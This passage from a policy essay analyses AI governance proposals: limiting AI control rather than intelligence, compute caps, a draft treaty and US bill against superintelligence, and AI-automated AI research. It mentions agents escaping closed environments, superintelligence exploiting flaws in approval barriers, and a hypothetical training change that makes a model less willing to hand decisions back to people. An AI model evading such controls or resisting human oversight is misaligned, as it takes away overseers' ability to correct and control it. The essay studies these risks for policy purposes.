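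A related proposal would not limit how intelligent AI systems can be. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that a system's impact depends first on what it can act on, then on what it knows, and last on how intelligent it is. A simple program that controls a dam can flood a valley, so it is more dangerous than a brilliant one that can't even send a message. Luuk wants lawmakers to require audits of the permissions given to any AI with access to infrastructure, and to require several people's approval for critical actions. Luuk also wants developers to keep models in an advisory role by default.

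Luuk supports this with a model of discovery. An agent makes progress by testing ideas, of which a share *r* would work. With probability *β*, which stands for intelligence, it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. Each test therefore succeeds with probability

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

Suppose an ordinary agent has *β* = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has *β* = 0.9. If half of all ideas work, the ordinary agent succeeds in 55% of tests and the superintelligent one in 95%, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred works, they succeed in 10.9% and 90.1% of tests, and the superintelligent agent is about 8.3 times as fast. With these values of *β*, it can never be more than nine times as fast. Each test also takes just as long however clever the agent is, so a drug trial would still last for months if a superintelligent agent had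 designed the drug.

When steps that needed authorisation were added to the simulations, the superintelligent agent's advantage in a purely digital setting fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The advantage shrinks because approval adds the same delay for both agents. If one agent needs 90 days and another 10, a 30-day approval period raises these to 120 and 40, so a ninefold advantage becomes threefold.

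The ceiling of nine follows from the assumptions, because if the ordinary agent scores 0.1 and perfection scores 1, no agent can be more than ten times as good as the ordinary one. The result about approvals is more useful because people gain thirty days to examine what the faster agent plans to do. The shrinking ratio is not what makes the result useful, since the faster agent still finishes first.

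They gain this only if the agent can't get around the approval step. Luuk accepts that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence would find in time, restricting its control would be futile and only alignment would help. According to the proposal, nobody has shown this, since an agent must find the flaw, be able to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. Still, in 2026 agents well short of superintelligence got out of supposedly closed environments. Luuk concedes that purely digital settings are the weak point, for example where software can transfer money at machine speed, and recommends physical keys and similar barriers there.

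Luuk also argues against limiting intelligence, because nobody could reduce an AI's intelligence in time if it improved itself quickly, and limits on control would have time to work if it improved slowly. This is a fair objection to weakening a system that is already running, but not to a cap that applies before anyone trains it. Limits on intelligence and limits on control also fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to have both.

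### Proof before development

Aguirre's other measures apply before training. Companies would report, by a common standard, how much computation they use to train and run their models. Laws and security features in the specialised chips would impose hard caps on both amounts. Above a certain level of risk, a developer would have to provide guarantees of safety and controllability before building the system and again before deploying it. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this through the supply chain because only a handful of companies make the chips.

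Computation is a rough measure of a system's danger, because better methods can produce a more capable system with the same amount. But an inspector can measure computation before the system exists, when its abilities cannot yet be measured.

The policy puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the AI Security Institute's letter suggests that no developer could now meet it for a much more capable system. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful models. The policy would therefore stop the most advanced training for now. Unlike an outright ban, it would let a company resume that training once it found a method of control, so the company would have a commercial reason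 to pay for that research.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's risk of causing human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life together with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, but acknowledge that lawyers dispute its exact content. Even if they are right, states would still have to decide whether to license dangerous systems or ban them.

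### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025, researchers, public figures and many others began signing a statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The first condition resembles the demand for proof. The second goes further, because even a company with a perfect safety case would have to wait for public support.

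*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, turns the statement into a draft treaty. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because these would let developers keep making AI more capable without using more computation.

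Inspectors would locate AI chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs around 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the upper limit, but only about a week to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore stop a small group from quickly training a large model in secret, but not from running experiments without the required approval.

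The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need approval to deploy advanced systems. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

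*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence too broadly. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That describes AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that it describes models already on sale. A second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but an evaluator would need a safe way to test for this ability.

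A permanent ban is also harder to justify by the requirement than a conditional one. If people learned to understand and direct a superintelligence, the requirement would no longer justify forbidding it. Sanders and Casar could reply that a condition would encourage companies to claim too early that they have met it, and that a later Congress could repeal the ban.

### AI research done by AI

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. The headline figure in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) comes from a securities filing. Engineers increasingly direct the coding and review the results instead of writing code themselves. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

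METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. If METR is right, people have about half as long to examine each advance before the next one.

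Anthropic is not unusual. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary on the AI Security Institute's letter, cites OpenAI's figure that each of its researchers directs nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent the whole day checking that work would have about ten minutes per hour of it. The agents complete almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without help.

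Whether people still control the direction of this work depends on which decisions count. Managers at Anthropic and OpenAI choose the aims, allocate the chips and decide whether to release a model. The research tracks their reasons in the sense that they could order the agents to work on something else tomorrow.

The character of the next model depends partly on many smaller choices about which experiments to run, which training data to discard and which results to believe. Suppose an agent assigned to improve a model's programming finds a change in training that works but also makes the model less willing to hand difficult decisions back to people. The programming score rises and a researcher approves the change, though nobody has chosen the side effect. After a hundred such changes, the managers might still have full authority over the research without understanding what they had built.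 They would then fail the tracing condition, because nobody would know the system well enough to answer for it.

A rule that applied only at deployment would come too late, because development happens before a customer sees the model. A ban on AI-written code would be far too broad. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A good test is whether a person who understands the changes decides what goes into the next model. The share of code that AI writes is a worse test, because an engineer can direct and check code she didn't type.

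Large training runs are a practical point at which to require human approval. Most AI research is digital and therefore fast, and Luuk's barriers are weakest in that case. A major run, however, needs a great many chips, and somebody has to allocate them. A licensing rule could require a named person to approve the run after independent evaluators had tested the previous model and examined what the agents changed. The rule would not catch improvements that need little computation, such as a better way to use an existing model.

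Outside checks also need evidence. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR found most informative from the published assessment, saying the details could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but the public now has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing why METR reached them. A government evaluator bound to secrecy could examine the full evidence, but it would also need the power to delay a training run if the evidence was bad.

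During the UN General Assembly in September, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Four days later, Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (2026) made the same demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, in response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models. Companies can answer that AI agents also speed up safety research. That is a good reason to let agents look for flaws in existing models, but not to let them design more capable ones without close supervision.

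These developments also weaken the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues meant it to take effect before AI could automate AI research, and they warned that progress could make it less effective. Agents that find better algorithms on a modest number of chips would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a huge training run.

### What delay would cost

The first policy would slow many offices and hospitals a little, because someone would have to check the work. The later policies could delay whole technologies, including cures. Aguirre accepts these delays, arguing that medical advances would be of little use if a race to AGI ended in war or social collapse.

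How much delay would be worthwhile depends on disputed numbers. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent half of those deaths, a policy that postponed it by ten years would result in 300 million deaths that AGI would have prevented, or about 3.75% of a world population of 8 billion. If only people alive today are counted, the policy would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 3.75 percentage points. If AGI would save only a million lives a year, a reduction of more than 0.125 points would be enough.

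Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who accepts that figure and expects ten years of research to halve the risk should favour the delay even in the first case, but someone who puts the risk at 1% should not. Critics of a pause can therefore take human life seriously. They still have to explain why they expect AGI to be powerful enough to transform medicine without being especially dangerous.

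### Rivals who carry on

A national law binds every company in the country, so no domestic competitor gains by ignoring it, but it doesn't bind foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore achieve little by itself, apart from giving the United States something to offer in negotiations.

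Aguirre replies that winning the race would be worthless because AGI would absorb power instead of granting it. In his view, the United States and China are competing over "which nation superintelligence gets first", and both lose if nobody can control the system.

The reply is right about an uncontrollable system, but governments don't know that theirs would be uncontrollable. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a race. A controllable superintelligence is worth +100 to the winner and −100 to the loser, while an uncontrollable one is worth −1,000 to each. The table gives the expected result for one state.

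| Chance that it is uncontrollable | Both stop | Both race | Only this state races | Only the other state races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −200 | −120 | −280 |
| 5% | 0 | −50 | +45 | −145 |

In either case, both states do better by stopping together than by racing. But a state that stops alone does worse than one that races, so fear of an uncontrollable system doesn't justify stopping while a rival carries on.

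Whether an agreement would last depends partly on the risk that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. If the risk is 20%, a state does better to stop if its rival has stopped, so it needs only reliable evidence that the rival has done so. If the risk is 5%, the state would gain by cheating, so the agreement also needs penalties. With these invented values, penalties become necessary when the risk falls below about 9%. Convincing governments that a superintelligence might be uncontrollable would therefore make a treaty easier to keep as well as to sign.

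The figures leave out the possibility that racing makes loss of control more likely, because hurried developers test less. They also rest on the assumption that each state is a single actor. A company's founder might accept a risk that citizens would reject, or race because he thinks others will build the system anyway.

### Who grants the licence

A licensing body would decide who may build the most powerful AI systems. It might favour companies that can afford lawyers, or exempt its own government's army and intelligence services. Such an exemption would undermine the policy, because a secret military system could escape control as easily as a commercial one, and fewer people would be able to notice.

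The draft treaty has the same problem on a larger scale, because most of humanity would have no say over when the prohibition ended. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which could admit others later. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where power lies, and the treaty would be useless if either country rejected it. They admit that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

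Giving everyone the most capable models would spread power more widely, but once a company publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. *Keep the Future Human* suggests separating control of the technology from its rewards. Public or non-profit bodies could develop AI under democratic oversight, and governments could invest taxes on AI companies in a fund that pays dividends to citizens. The fund would share the income, but a dividend would not give citizens a vote on what the laboratory builds.

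Licensing needs limits for the same reason. The licensing body should publish its reasons, let independent courts review them, and hold government projects to the same tests as private ones. Inspectors could keep technical details secret while disclosing that an exemption exists. Legislatures could make every exemption expire unless they voted to renew it, so that someone would have to defend it in public.
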